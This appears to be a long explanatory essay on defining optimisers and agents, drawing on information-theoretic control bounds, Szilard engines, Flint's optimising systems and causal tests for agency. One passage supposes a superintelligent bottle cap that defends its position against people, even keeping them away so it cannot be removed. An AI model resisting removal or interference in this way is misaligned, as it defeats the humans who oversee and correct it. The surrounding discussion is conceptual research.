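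Touchette and Lloyd use the same example with a binary digit in place of the coin. In a longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, they add a faulty sensor. If the sensor misreads a fair coin 10% of the time, the device removes 0.53 bits instead of 1. If it is wrong half the time, the device removes nothing. If it is always wrong, the device removes the full bit again, but the coin always ends up tails. The bound therefore concerns the spread of outcomes, and a device can reach it while missing its target every time.

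In the longer paper, Touchette and Lloyd also prove that a blind controller, one that cannot observe the system, gains nothing by varying its actions at random, because some single action always removes at least as much entropy as any random mixture. A second output therefore doesn't help such a controller narrow the future. For example, if a coin already shows heads 90% of the time, turning it over at random raises the entropy from 0.47 bits to 1 bit.

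The proof of the bound is short:

1. Once the controller has its reading, it acts like a blind controller facing a smaller set of possibilities.
2. For each reading, it can therefore remove at most ΔH_open from the entropy that remains.
3. On average, the reading itself has already reduced the entropy by I(X;C).
4. Averaging over the readings gives a total of at most ΔH_open + I(X;C). Ignoring which reading occurred can only add entropy, so the limit still holds for someone who doesn't know it.

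One observed bit can still make more than one bit of difference. Consider a closed lock with 1,024 possible codes. After a minute, it switches to a random code unless someone has opened it with the current one. Suppose the current code is equally likely to be either of two codes stored in a device, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty. If the device guesses, it opens the lock half the time and otherwise leaves 1,024 equally likely codes, so the entropy rises to 1 + ½ × 10 = 6 bits. If the device can read one digit that distinguishes the two codes, it opens the lock every time, and the entropy falls to 0.

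One bit of observation, used to choose between two outputs, has made a difference of 6 bits. The bound still holds because, as the longer paper states, ΔH_open is a maximum over all starting distributions as well as all actions. If the code were certain from the beginning, a blind device could enter it and keep the entropy at 0, so ΔH_open is 0. The device that sees the digit removes 1 bit, which is within the bound of 0 + 1. The bound doesn't limit how badly the same device would have done from the same start without its observation.

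### Wentworth's question

In 2023, John Wentworth conjectured that a system can gain at most one bit of optimisation by observing one more bit.

His measure differs from Touchette and Lloyd's. He imagines giving the system a random goal and asks how much someone could learn about the goal from the outcome alone. The most they could learn, in bits, is the system's optimisation. The device that presses the reset button scores 0, because the machine ends up in its start state whatever the goal. The coin-turning device scores 1 bit if it can see the coin, because it can then produce heads or tails on request, and 0 if it can't. A fixed output always scores 0.

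Other cases refuted the conjecture, though the coin fits it. One participant in the discussion imagined a gate that passes on a long number only if its parity (odd or even) matches a hidden bit, and otherwise passes on zero. A sender who doesn't know the hidden bit loses about half the messages, while one who knows it can get every message through. For long numbers, observing that single bit roughly doubles the sender's control.

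Wentworth's own counterexample, which built on such suggestions, is more extreme. A channel carries a million-bit message, but only if the sender also enters a random 50-bit password. A sender who hasn't seen the password has a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance of guessing it, and so controls only about a billionth of a bit on average. Observing the password's 50 bits raises this to about a million bits. Wentworth suggested that each observed bit might at best roughly double a system's optimisation.

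Both counterexamples involve a sender who can already produce an enormous number of messages and lacks only the information needed to choose the right one, so they don't show that a system with a small output can score highly. If the sender instead has a binary output, then once we fix what it has observed, its goal can affect the outcome only through that output. Two outputs can distinguish at most two groups of goals, so the score is at most 1 bit, even if the sender has observed every detail of its surroundings. For example, a device with one on/off output could store the 50-bit password and still be unable to enter it in a single action.

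Another writer replied to Wentworth that the password works only because somebody has already arranged the world around it. The reply models the world as a long tape of binary digits governed by reversible laws, which never destroy information. A simple lock compares two digits and swaps two others if they match. In one version of these laws, the lock takes three instructions, each of which refers to three places on the tape. If the tape has about a million digits, each place takes 20 bits to specify, so a lock that controls a single swap takes 180 bits. The lock also uses up two digits that somebody had to set in advance.

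Compression complicates this accounting. Suppose the laws allow a comparison and a swap in one instruction with four addresses. Swapping 1,000 pairs of digits then takes 80,000 bits of instructions if we list the swaps one by one, but only about 90 if we write "repeat this 1,000 times". The reply concludes that a little knowledge can produce a lot of optimisation, though only in a world already set up for it, and that probably no strict theorem equates knowledge with optimisation. This seems right, since a bank password of a few dozen bits can move a fortune, but only if there is a bank and the person using the password knows what a bank is.

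### A switch between two prepared futures

One reader of this reply argued that if a switch determines which of two paths the world takes, whoever built the switch did nearly all of the narrowing by reducing the possible futures to two. On this argument, the switch contributes only one bit, however rare those two futures are.

Suppose there were 1,048,576 equally likely futures (2²⁰) before a builder arranged things so that only two remained, with a switch to choose between them. The builder removed 19 bits and the switch removes the last one. If there had been about a trillion futures (2⁴⁰), the builder would have removed 39 bits and the switch would still remove one. Connecting the switch to more machinery doesn't change this. A button that opens ten doors at once still controls only 1 bit, and controlling 10 bits would take a separate button for each door.

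But the argument assumes that the switch was equally likely to go either way. Suppose that, without the device, the switch would have ended up on the better side only once in 1,000 times. A device that reliably puts it there scores about 10 bits on Yudkowsky's measure, since −log₂(1/1,000) is 9.97. Yet it removes only about 0.01 bits of uncertainty, because anyone could already have predicted the switch's position with 99.9% confidence before the device acted. So a binary output never removes more than 1 bit of uncertainty about which of two futures will happen, but the improvement can score much more than 1 bit on Yudkowsky's measure if the default was reliably bad.

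Bits also vary in importance. Yudkowsky's switch that saves or destroys the world and a switch for a bedside lamp each control one bit. The number of bits measures how much choice a switch leaves open, so someone deciding whether to guard the switch would need to know what it controls.

### Adding up decisions

A system with a binary output can act many times. Twenty yes/no answers have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations, enough to single out one item from a set of that size. A system with a fixed output can't single out an item this way, because repeating the output gives only one possible combination.

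Twenty answers carry the full 20 bits only if each one splits the remaining possibilities in half, and something has to record the answers. Twenty independent answers that are "no" 90% of the time carry only about 9.4 bits in total, enough to single out one item in roughly 670. Errors also accumulate, so if each of the twenty answers is right 99% of the time, the chance that all are right is only 82%.

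Touchette and Lloyd's original bound covers a single action. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) reports analogous results for repeated actions. The version for repeated actions in Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper counts, at each step, only the information that the controller's earlier states did not already provide, so if a thermostat takes the same reading twice, that information is counted only once.

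Suppose a room warms by 1° an hour when the heating is on and cools by 1° an hour when it is off. The starting temperature is equally likely to be any whole number from 12° to 19°, so it has 3 bits of entropy. Each hour, the thermostat turns the heating on if the room is at 15° or below and off if it is at 16° or above. The table shows how many of the eight possible starting temperatures have led to each temperature after each decision.

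| | 12° | 13° | 14° | 15° | 16° | 17° | 18° | 19° | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 bits |
| After 1 decision | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 bits |
| After 2 decisions | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.81 bits |
| After 3 decisions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |

Three binary decisions have removed 2 bits of entropy. The room then alternates between 15° and 16° until something disturbs it. If the heating had stayed on or off throughout, all eight temperatures would have shifted together and the entropy would still be 3 bits. In this simple room, ΔH_open is therefore 0 and the thermostat's readings account for all the narrowing.

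The three outputs carry 2.5 bits about the starting temperature rather than the full 3, because someone who has seen the first output can partly predict the second and third. A fourth output provides the remaining half-bit. Later outputs add no information, because someone with a record of the first four could predict them all.

Real rooms lose heat through the walls, faster when they are warmer, so different starting temperatures tend to converge even if the heating is stuck. Some of the narrowing is therefore due to the building, whatever the thermostat does. Open windows and changes in the weather also keep adding uncertainty about the temperature, which the thermostat then has to reduce.

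A binary controller can keep up with new uncertainty only if the uncertainty arrives slowly enough. Touchette and Lloyd apply their bound to a chaotic system, in which small differences in the starting position grow at every step. If every available action multiplies the range of possible positions by at least 2^λ, the controller needs at least λ bits per step to stop the range from growing. A binary output can use at most 1 bit per step, which can be enough if the range doubles. If the range triples, the controller needs log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, so no device with a single binary output per step could stop the growth, however good its sensors or however much computing it did between steps.

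### The physical value of one decision

Physics gives a binary decision a maximum yield in joules. The thought experiment behind this figure is a version of Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that uses observations of individual molecules to extract work from heat. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) describes the physicist Leo Szilard's engine as a detailed version of the demon. It works as follows:

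1. A box at temperature T contains a single gas molecule. Someone slides a partition into the middle, so the molecule is equally likely to be on either side.
2. The operator observes which side it is on, which yields 1 bit.
3. The operator attaches a weight to the partition so that the molecule lifts it when it pushes the partition towards the empty side.
4. The gas slowly expands to fill the box, drawing in heat from the surroundings and lifting the weight.

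The pressure of a single molecule in a volume V is kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. Adding up the work done as the volume doubles gives

W = ∫ (kT/V) dV = kT ln 2.

At 300 K, roughly room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, the most that even a perfect engine can yield per cycle. The binary decision is which way to attach the weight. An operator who doesn't look will get it wrong half the time, and the molecule will then pull the weight down instead of lifting it.

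The engine turns heat into work without breaking the second law of thermodynamics, because the operator is left with a record of where the molecule was. Erasing that record to make room for the next one releases at least kT ln 2 of heat.

Koski, Maisi and colleagues (2014), in *Experimental realization of a Szilard engine with a single electron*, built a version with an electron in place of the molecule. Their "box" is two tiny metal islands, cooled to about 0.1 K and joined by a junction that an extra electron can hop across. They start each cycle by setting a voltage so that the electron is equally likely to be on either island. A detector then finds the electron, and a rapid change in the voltage traps it where it is. The direction of this change is the binary decision. As the apparatus slowly returns the voltage to its starting value, heat from the surroundings helps the electron start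 hopping again, and this heat reduces the work needed to complete the cycle.

Over 2,944 cycles, the engine yielded an average of 0.75 kT ln 2, or about 7 × 10⁻²⁵ joules at that temperature. When the measurement and the response were both correct, the average was about 0.9 kT ln 2. Errors accounted for the difference, because they pushed the electron into a high-energy state and wasted far more energy than a good cycle gained. Without a measurement, the voltage would change in the right direction only half the time, and each cycle would lose an estimated average of 1.55 kT ln 2. These figures imply that only about 3% of the actual cycles went wrong, and that each of those lost roughly 4 kT ln 2.

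The difference between measuring and guessing is 0.75 + 1.55 = 2.3 kT ln 2, more than the supposed maximum for one bit. As with the lock, the difference is this large because guessing is a poor way to run the engine blind. Leaving the voltage alone would use no energy, and compared with that, measuring the bit gains 0.75 kT ln 2, which is within the limit.

A thermostat's relay stays within the limit, even though a 2-kilowatt heater under its control releases about 7 × 10²³ times as much energy each second as Szilard's engine could extract from one bit at room temperature. The heater's energy comes from the mains, and the relay only switches it on or off. As with the switch between two futures, somebody had to prepare the supply beforehand.

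### Mutual information as a definition of optimisers

If blind devices get their narrowing from their surroundings, we might define optimisers as the devices that don't. Recent work on the theory of agents uses Touchette and Lloyd's bound to make this distinction by testing for information. If a device removes more entropy than any blind device could, its mutual information with its surroundings must have been at least as large as the difference.

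In one worked example, a computer holds a random string of five binary digits. If a device guesses the string, the computer changes it to 00000, and otherwise the string stays the same. A blind device can remove at most 1 bit of entropy, whatever the starting distribution. If a device reduces the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83, a drop of 2.17, it must have had at least 1.17 bits of information about the string. One binary output carries at most 1 bit, so an observer can conclude that the device has more than two possible guesses without having seen any of them.

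The inference is often loose. The device in this example reads the first four digits and always guesses that the fifth is 1, so it has 4 bits. Better tests make the inference tighter. If every string ends in 1, the device removes all 4 bits of entropy, and the observer can infer that it has at least 3 bits.

We also can't infer narrowing from mutual information alone. If a device read all five digits and guessed the opposite of each, its guesses would have the full 5 bits of mutual information with the string, but they would always be wrong and the device would narrow nothing.

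We also can't just replace entropy with expected utility. Some combination of starting state and action produces the largest possible gain in utility, and a blind device that starts in that state and takes that action will achieve it. The blind term therefore equals the largest possible gain, so no device can exceed it. Work from 2026 tries to extend the inference to goal-directed optimisation.

One proposed definition based on these ideas has three conditions. An optimiser makes observations that increase its mutual information with the thing it optimises. Its actions reduce the entropy of that thing. The more it has observed, the more its actions reduce that entropy. On this definition, a person's liver doesn't optimise their bank account, because it has no information about the account and wouldn't act differently if it did.

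A device that always presses the reset button meets the second condition, scoring 10 bits, but fails the third because no observation changes what it does. Any device with a fixed output fails the third condition for the same reason. The coin-turning device meets all three conditions. So does a household thermostat, which has one bit of information about whether the room is too cold and one bit of output to act on it.

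A thermostat in deep space fails the second condition, as did the cheap heater that improved a room while widening its range of temperatures. The thermostat lets the temperature move between 20° and 22°, whereas without heating the temperature would stay at about 2.7 K forever. Yet the thermostat is doing exactly what it does in a house. The device whose sensor is always wrong passes the condition, even though it turns every coin to the face its owner didn't want.

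The definition also excludes information that someone used in advance. A gardener who knows the local climate might set a sprinkler to run every evening at eight. The gardener passes the test but the sprinkler doesn't. That seems reasonable, but Filan's programmer wants to know what a piece of code will do, and whether the relevant information arrived before or after the code started running may not matter for that. Another drawback for this purpose, which the proposal's author acknowledged, is that someone has to watch the system in action to apply the definition.

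A definition of an optimiser may also need to separate what a system observes from what it optimises. A doctor might read a patient's genome to prevent a disease, without trying to change the genome. Without that separation, the smoke alarm would again fail to qualify, because it senses the air in the kitchen but affects the people upstairs.

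## Telling an optimiser from an object that only holds things in place

Filan gives two counterexamples, a bottle cap and a liver, to definitions that compare an outcome with what would happen if the system were absent or acted at random. The cap and the liver each make a large difference to something they do not seem to be optimising.

### The bottle cap and the liver

Filan credits the bottle cap example to Abram Demski. The cap makes the water much more likely to stay in the bottle, but Filan thinks it is only a rigid object, made by an optimiser who wanted the water to stay there.

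Filan concedes that this example isn't very compelling. Yudkowsky's comparison of message lengths already excludes the cap, because "a rigid object of this shape" is a simpler description than any description of its goals. But Filan is uncomfortable relying on this. He thinks a system should still count as an optimiser if it optimises badly, in complicated ways that anyone could predict from its source code.

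The liver is too complicated for the same defence. If Filan's liver stopped working, he would die and earn nothing. Given how the rest of his body works, it is also hard to imagine anything his liver could do to make him much richer. His liver therefore does about as well for his bank balance as any liver could, but it seems wrong to say that it is optimising his bank balance. He would rather say that it breaks down waste products and makes proteins and digestive chemicals.

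One reader replied that optimisers produced both objects, since a manufacturer designed the cap and evolution shaped the liver. The reader proposed keeping the comparison but concluding only that the object is downstream of an optimiser for whatever it improves. Filan agreed that this mattered but thought it proved too much. Holiday Inns couldn't exist without the Earth's crust, but nothing that made the crust was optimising for hotels. The reader then added that the object must also be causally downstream of the optimiser. This handles the crust, because hotel builders came later. It handles the liver less well, because evolution came first but selected for reproduction, not for money.

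Another reader wanted a way to recognise that the liver affects the bank balance only through its owner's health, so that we could call the liver a health optimiser instead. Taken too far, this approach would imply that every object optimises only its immediate physical effects, so the reader also suggested a penalty for complicated descriptions.

Pointing to earlier optimisers explains how a device with a fixed output can suit its purpose so well. This explanation helps Filan's programmer less, because the programmer's controller was also produced by an optimiser, the training process. The programmer needs to know whether the controller has become an optimiser itself.

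### Flint's definition

Flint's *The ground of optimization* examines how one system, including any optimiser inside it, changes over time, instead of comparing two worlds. An optimising system tends to move from any configuration in its *basin of attraction* towards a smaller set of configurations, the *target configuration set*. It also has to keep moving towards that same set when disturbed along the way.

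A ball in a valley meets this definition. The basin is every position on the slopes, and the target is the bottom. If someone pushes the ball sideways halfway down, it still ends up at the bottom. But the system isn't robust to every disturbance, since the ball would stop rolling if someone turned it into a cube.

A later review pointed out that this is what dynamical systems theory calls an attractor, a connection Flint acknowledges. The reviewer also thought the requirement about disturbances was redundant, because a disturbance that leaves the system inside its basin only gives it a new starting point.

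Flint describes optimising systems by three further properties:

- **Robustness** is the number of ways in which we can disturb a system without changing where it ends up, and how large those disturbances can be. A self-driving car can cope with being put down on a different street, but not with changes to critical parts of its memory.
- **Duality** is how far we can separate the part that optimises from the part it optimises. With a robot moving a vase, the division is clear. With a growing tree it isn't, because no part of the tree does the growing to the rest.
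- **Retargetability** is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target while leaving it an optimising system. Changing a few memory cells can make the robot put the vase somewhere else, but no such change to a valley will make a ball roll to a new place. A tree is in between, because changing the shape of its leaves would mean editing the DNA in all of its cells.

A system with a binary output can still be easy to retarget. One reader noted that we can make a heating system aim for a higher temperature by turning up the thermostat's dial, or by tampering with the sensor so that it reads lower. Both changes affect steps that come before the thermostat switches the heating on or off. Changes to later steps, such as installing a more powerful boiler, tend not to move the target, because the thermostat will switch the boiler off sooner and the room will end up at much the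 same temperature.

### Why the cap fails and the liver gets no verdict

Flint gives two related reasons why a capped bottle isn't an optimising system. The target is the set of configurations in which the water is inside the bottle, and the basin is the same set, so the system never moves from a larger set into a smaller one. And if we take a water molecule out of the bottle, it has no tendency to go back in. Flint compares this to a rock on a beach, whose molecules stay bound together without moving towards any target.

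In a later discussion, Flint suggested measuring the degree of optimisation by comparing the size of the target set with that of the basin. If we express the ratio in bits, a system that moves from any of 1,024 configurations to a single one scores 10, while the capped bottle scores 0 because its basin and target set are the same size.

One critic objected that Flint had chosen the basin to suit his verdict, since he could have included water elsewhere in the room. Including that water makes no difference with an ordinary cap, which keeps it outside. But the critic imagined a cap that lets water molecules in but not out. The molecules in a sealed room would eventually hit the cap, pass through and get trapped, so the room would be an optimising system.

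A cap that did this for single molecules without using energy would be a version of Maxwell's demon, but larger one-way entrances are common. A lobster pot has a funnel that is easy to enter and hard to leave. The pot has no sensors and a fixed output, yet the system of the pot and the lobsters around it tends towards configurations with the lobsters inside. The lobsters provide all the movement. Flint's definition therefore separates objects that hold things in place from objects that gather things in, regardless of how many outputs they have.

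The requirement for a smaller target can also exclude systems that seem to be optimisers. One reader imagined a highly capable AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set in a particular position for as long as possible, and which drops that goal once anyone disturbs the pieces. Its basin and target are the same, as with the cap. This matters for null outputs because an AI guarding something can go years without acting. The AI can still count as an optimiser if we describe more of the room. If the basin includes configurations in which a cat is about to jump on the board, and the target is an undisturbed board with no cat nearby, then the AI moves the room into a smaller set of configurations.

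In the liver example, Flint treats the person and the whole economy as the system. The basin is every configuration in which a healthy person wants to make money, and the target is a high bank balance. Someone who wants money can usually get round a fair number of obstacles, so this is an optimising system, and the liver is a necessary part of it. But Flint says there need not be an answer to whether the liver is the part that optimises. He compares this to asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting, or whether the fuel pump is what really makes a car move. He would drop the concept of an optimiser here and ask only about the whole system.

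Filan replied that he does consider the liver an optimiser, because it performs its tasks reliably and keeps conditions in the body steady. He had asked only whether it optimises his income, and he thinks it doesn't. Flint's reply doesn't address which target to attribute to which part. It also doesn't help the programmer, who wants to know whether a piece of code, which is a part, is an optimiser.

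One reader extended the idea of an optimising system to single objects by proposing that an object solves a task if adding it to an environment turns that environment into an optimising system for the task. A thermostat's switch meets this definition, because a room with a heater and no switch doesn't return to the chosen temperature. But a liver also meets it for the task of making money, because a transplant can turn a dying person back into someone who overcomes obstacles to making money. The reader noticed a similar problem with accounting software, which forms an optimising system for correct accounts when an accountant uses it. Requiring the system to keep working whatever the human does might fix this by excluding the software, but it would also exclude any AI that depends on a cooperative user.

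### Optimising without an output

An optimising system in Flint's sense doesn't need to output anything. One of his examples is a team of builders in a closed chamber with supplies, a power source and a blueprint for a house. If someone sneaks in at night and removes a few walls, the builders put them back the next day. The chamber has no output channel, but its contents still move towards a finished house.

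The same reasoning applies to a sealed computer. Flint considers a computer running gradient descent, a method that looks for the lowest value of a function by repeatedly taking a small step downhill. The function has a single lowest point, and the computer keeps its best estimate of where that point is at a known place in memory. Flint insists on treating the whole machine as a physical object:

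1. The configurations are the possible arrangements of the atoms that make up the computer.
2. The basin is every arrangement in which the computer works and is running the algorithm.
3. The target is every arrangement in which those memory cells hold the right answer, or the nearest number they can store.

This description doesn't mention a screen or a cable, so the computer qualifies even if nobody ever reads the answer. It qualifies only because Flint lets the target lie inside the system. If the target had to lie outside the box, the computer wouldn't qualify, because it warms the room by roughly the same amount whichever answer it stores, and the room doesn't tend towards any configuration that depends on that answer. The sealed computer therefore optimises the contents of its memory but not the room. Someone who uses "optimiser" to mean something that steers the outside world would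 say the computer isn't one, but would have to reconsider if anyone copied down the answer.

### Overwriting the estimate

Flint's clearest illustration is a short program that calculates the square root of 2 by minimising (x² − 2)². The slope of this function is 4x(x² − 2), and at each step the program subtracts a thousandth of the slope from its current estimate of x. If it starts at 1, the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004. The estimate then rises by smaller and smaller amounts towards 1.41421356.

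Suppose someone uses a debugger to overwrite the estimate with 1.8 while the program is running. The slope there is 4 × 1.8 × (3.24 − 2) = 8.928, so the next estimate is about 1.791, and the estimates move back down towards the root. The program doesn't detect or record the interference. Each step depends only on the current estimate, so the program continues from an overwritten estimate as it would from any other. Most programs don't recover this way. Overwriting an important variable in a running web server, for instance, would probably cause a wrong result or a crash.

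The basin is smaller than Flint suggests, though. He describes the starting configurations as every number the computer can represent, but with the step size he gives, the program reliably finds 1.41421356 only from positive numbers below about 15.9. (Even there, it stops immediately if the number is close enough to 0 for the slope to be negligible.) Other values lead elsewhere:

| Estimate overwritten with | Result |
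|---|---|
| 1.8 | returns to 1.41421356 |
| −1 | goes to −1.41421356, which makes the function just as small |
| 0 | stops immediately, because the slope there is zero |
| 30 | jumps to about −78, then swings ever further out until the computer cannot store the number |

This shows that even a ten-line program can have a basin with edges its author didn't mention, and that finding them takes either algebra or a wide range of tests. It is consistent with Flint's statement elsewhere that every basin has a finite extent.

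### A recogniser that answers yes or no

Eric Drexler argues that many useful AI systems are not goal-directed agents. When Flint discusses Drexler, he gives an example with a minimal output, a system that identifies faces with a feed-forward neural network. Such a network passes an image through a series of layers once, without looping back. Flint says that this is an AI system but not an optimising system.

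Flint doesn't work through this case, but the square-root program suggests a reason for the verdict. Suppose the network answers "face" or "no face", and someone overwrites a value in one of its middle layers. The later layers compute from the wrong value. A small error may not change the answer, because the final score only has to stay on the same side of a threshold, but no later step restores the original value.

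Every program that prints yes or no takes its possible inputs to just two answers, even if it is always wrong, so the network doesn't count as an optimiser merely because it does this with millions of images, though two answers may look like a very small target set. The more interesting target is the correct answer. The recogniser fails as an optimiser because it does not correct itself, meaning it has no tendency to return to that answer after a disturbance. It would fail for the same reason if it printed a long description of each face.

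One critic considered a program that repeatedly sets a variable to 0. If we overwrite the variable, the program sets it back to 0 on the next pass, so it satisfies Flint's definition even though it always does the same thing. Like the reset button, it removes entropy with a fixed output.

The same critic noticed that we can make any system look like a powerful optimiser by adding irrelevant variables to its description. If we add ten binary variables that always return to 0, the basin becomes 1,024 times larger while the target set stays the same size, so the system's measured optimisation rises by 10 bits. The critic suggested requiring the simplest description, but doubted that two observers would agree on which one that is.

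### Leaves, knives and balls at rest

Other objections concern things that wear out or decay. Almost any leaf ends up as soil, and a hot rock cools to the temperature of the air. One critic argued that Flint's definition would count nearly everything that changes in a predictable direction with age as an optimiser, including people, because their skin wrinkles.

Flint's reply depends on the size of the target set. Most ways of arranging a leaf's atoms are not leaves, so decay takes the leaf into a set almost as large as the whole space of configurations. He uses the same argument to deny that the universe optimises for disorder, though he allows that it might be an extremely weak optimising system.

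The critic then gave more examples, including a knife that gets blunter with use, a leaf that turns yellow in the sun and a spaceship leaving Earth. Flint's reply arguably covers the knife, because an edge can be blunt in many more ways than it can be sharp, and the spaceship, because there are many more places far from Earth than near it. It is less clear whether the reply covers the leaf.

However, this reply may exclude Flint's own examples. When a ball comes to rest at the bottom of a valley, its energy turns into heat, and there are vastly more ways to spread that energy among the atoms of the ball and the ground than to keep it in the ball's motion. If we count every atom, the ball at rest belongs to the larger set of configurations. Another critic argued more generally that no closed system moves into a smaller set of configurations, because its entropy never falls. This critic thought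 that a mushroom growing in a sealed chamber of soil and air should count if a tree does, but the mushroom increases the chamber's entropy.

*The ground of optimization* deals with part of this problem by suggesting that we assume an external power supply, or say only that a system tends towards its target up to some time T. Dovetail likewise suggests that optimisation can be a temporary property of a system's path. Under either suggestion, we would still have to choose which features of the system to count. We get the intuitive answer if we ignore the heat and count only the ball's position, but then a critic can do the same with the leaf and count only its colour.

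Whether something counts as an optimising system also depends on the choice of target. Flint says that billiard balls bouncing around a table are not an optimising system, because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest. But the balls always stop somewhere, so the table qualifies if the target is only that they are all stationary. Flint accepted this when the critic raised it. He also says that a satellite isn't an optimising system, because one knocked off course stays in its new orbit. Another reader pointed out that air resistance slowly brings many satellites down, so the same satellite qualifies if the target is a pile of scorched wreckage on the Earth's surface. A satellite with thrusters that correct its course against this drag qualifies if the target is its orbit, even if each thruster can only be on or off. If the target is the wreckage, the thrusters are the disturbance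 instead of the drag.

Dovetail accepts that attractors count as optimisers. They recognise that very simple attractors are poor examples, because people are interested in optimisation that is unusual or impressive, but they would rather treat agents as a more interesting class of optimisers than exclude the simple cases. This is more consistent than counting the ball as an optimiser but not the cooling rock. It also means that something with a fixed output can still be part of an optimising system. However, the label becomes less informative, because a programmer who learns that some code has an attractor knows only that it tends to settle somewhere.

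### Solving the problem in one go

Flint's definition may also exclude too much. One reader described a program that minimises a function by algebra. To minimise (x − 3)², for example, it works out that the slope is 2x − 6, sets this equal to zero and gets x = 3. The program doesn't start with an estimate and improve it, so nothing seems to move towards a target. The reader objected that Flint's definition requires time, while the problem of finding a function's lowest point doesn't involve time.

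One could reply that every program runs on a physical computer. If we take the computer's state before the run as the starting point, its memory moves from many possible initial contents to one in which the answer is 3. The program then has a basin and a target, but not much robustness. If someone changes the 6 to an 8 halfway through, the program will solve 2x − 8 = 0 and return 4. A program that used gradient descent on the same function would recover from an equally large change to its estimate.

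The reader also pointed to programs that combine both methods. Some algorithms for large matrix problems improve an estimate step by step within each small subproblem, then combine the results without further search. Flint's definition then clearly covers only the parts that work on subproblems, and their objectives differ from the whole program's. If an AI reasoned this way, someone who checked the objective of every loop might still not know what the AI was aiming at.

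Flint's definition tests whether a process corrects disturbances, not whether it finds the best answer. If an optimiser is anything that reliably finds optima, the one-shot solver is a counterexample to this definition, and a similar question arises for definitions based on internal search. But two programs that print the same answer will have the same effect on anyone who reads only the printout, even if they use different methods.

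### A test by disturbance

Flint's definition can be turned into a practical test, provided that the tester chooses the target and the boundary of the system beforehand. Otherwise, wherever the system ends up can become its target. The test has three parts:

1. Start the system from many different configurations, or change its configuration while it is running.
2. Put obstacles in its way.
3. Record the range of starting points and obstacles over which it still reaches the target.

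Adding obstacles is a separate step because they change how the system behaves, not just where it starts. In Flint's example, a ball rolls to the bottom of a valley from any point on the slopes, but stops if someone builds a barrier across its path. A robot built to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over the barrier. Both are optimising systems, but the one with the robot is more robust. Flint treats the difference between optimising and not optimising as a matter of degree.

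The need for obstacles is clearest when we compare a fixed output with a binary one. Suppose a room has a 2,000-watt heater and loses 100 watts for every degree it is warmer than the air outside. If the heater is stuck on, the room settles 20° above the outside temperature, where heat loss equals heat gain. An identical room has a working thermostat set to 20°.

On a day when it is 0° outside, both rooms end up at 20°, whether they start at 5° or 35°. Varying the starting point therefore tells us nothing about which heater is stuck. Varying the weather does:

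| Temperature outside | Room with the heater stuck on | Room with the thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| −10° | 10° | 10° |
| 0° | 20° | 20° |
| 10° | 30° | 20° |
| 20° | 40° | 20° |
| 25° | 45° | 25° |

The stuck heater reaches the target at only one outside temperature. With one extra output, the thermostat reaches it at any outside temperature from 0° to 20°. Below that range the heater isn't powerful enough, and above it the thermostat has no way to cool the room.

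One reader asked what would change if a bottle cap were superintelligent, devoted to staying on its bottle and equipped with arms that could manufacture things. On a quiet shelf it would look exactly like an ordinary cap, and both would stay on if somebody tipped the bottle over. But if somebody unscrewed each cap by half a turn, the ordinary one would stay loose, while the superintelligent one could tighten itself again or build something to keep people away. The reader doubted that human beings could get it off at all. The superintelligent cap would stay on in a much wider range of circumstances than the ordinary cap, including some designed to defeat it.

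Another reader asked how to count or weight circumstances, since a boulder outperforms a person in some contexts. For instance, a boulder is better than most people at staying on a hillside through a year of storms, but it won't climb back up after a crane moves it to the valley. Counting the disturbances each one survives would hide this difference, so the record should list the disturbances themselves.

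The size of a disturbance can also be misleading. Flicking an off switch is a tiny physical change, but it can stop a very capable machine. Flint's robot can overcome large barriers in the valley, yet changing a single bit of its code might disable it or make it carry the ball to the highest point instead of the lowest. It therefore helps to record disturbances to the device separately from disturbances to the thing it acts on. If a system withstands large changes to the ball but not small changes to the robot, that is some evidence that the robot is steering the ball. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a well-built AI might keep working after losing one of its servers.

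## Testing whether the output depends on its effects

Changing the weather shows whether a thermostat responds to the temperature, but not whether it responds to what its own switch does. Suppose an electrician connects the thermostat to an air conditioner, so that "on" cools the room. When the room gets too cold, the thermostat will still switch on and make it colder. A person working the same switch by hand would notice after a few tries and start turning it off when the room was too cold.

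*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this difference to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. One example is a firm that sets its price to maximise profit, which would probably charge a different price if it knew that customers had become more sensitive to price. The paper contrasts the firm with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock would do well on any measure based on results, but it wouldn't grow if the pipe got wider. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the definition for AI systems under the name "functional agency".

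### The causal test

Kenton and colleagues illustrate their test with a mouse that stands in the middle of a row of three squares and has a binary output, left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 90% and on the left with probability 10%. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%, and going left gets it with probability 30%.

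A *mechanism* is the rule by which one thing depends on others. The slipperiness of the ice, the odds on the cheese and the mouse's own decision rule are all mechanisms. The test goes as follows:

1. Change one mechanism and hold the others fixed, apart from the mouse's decision rule. For example, put the cheese on the left 90% of the time, and give the mouse enough tries to notice. Going left now succeeds 70% of the time. If the mouse starts going left, its rule depends on where the cheese is.
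2. Repeat the change after cutting off any later effects of the thing that changed. Getting the cheese has no later effects in this example, so the mouse still responds. The ice gives a different result. If the mouse's position made no difference to whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice.
3. Repeat the change after disconnecting the mouse's choice, so that it ends up in the same place whichever way it turns. The mouse now has no reason to adjust.
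4. If the response survives step 2 and disappears at step 3, classify the mouse's choice as a decision and the cheese as what the decision is for.

Step 3 excludes changes that have nothing to do with the effects of the output. If damp weather makes a thermostat's relay stick, the weather changes the thermostat's rule, but it would do so even if the thermostat weren't connected to a heater.

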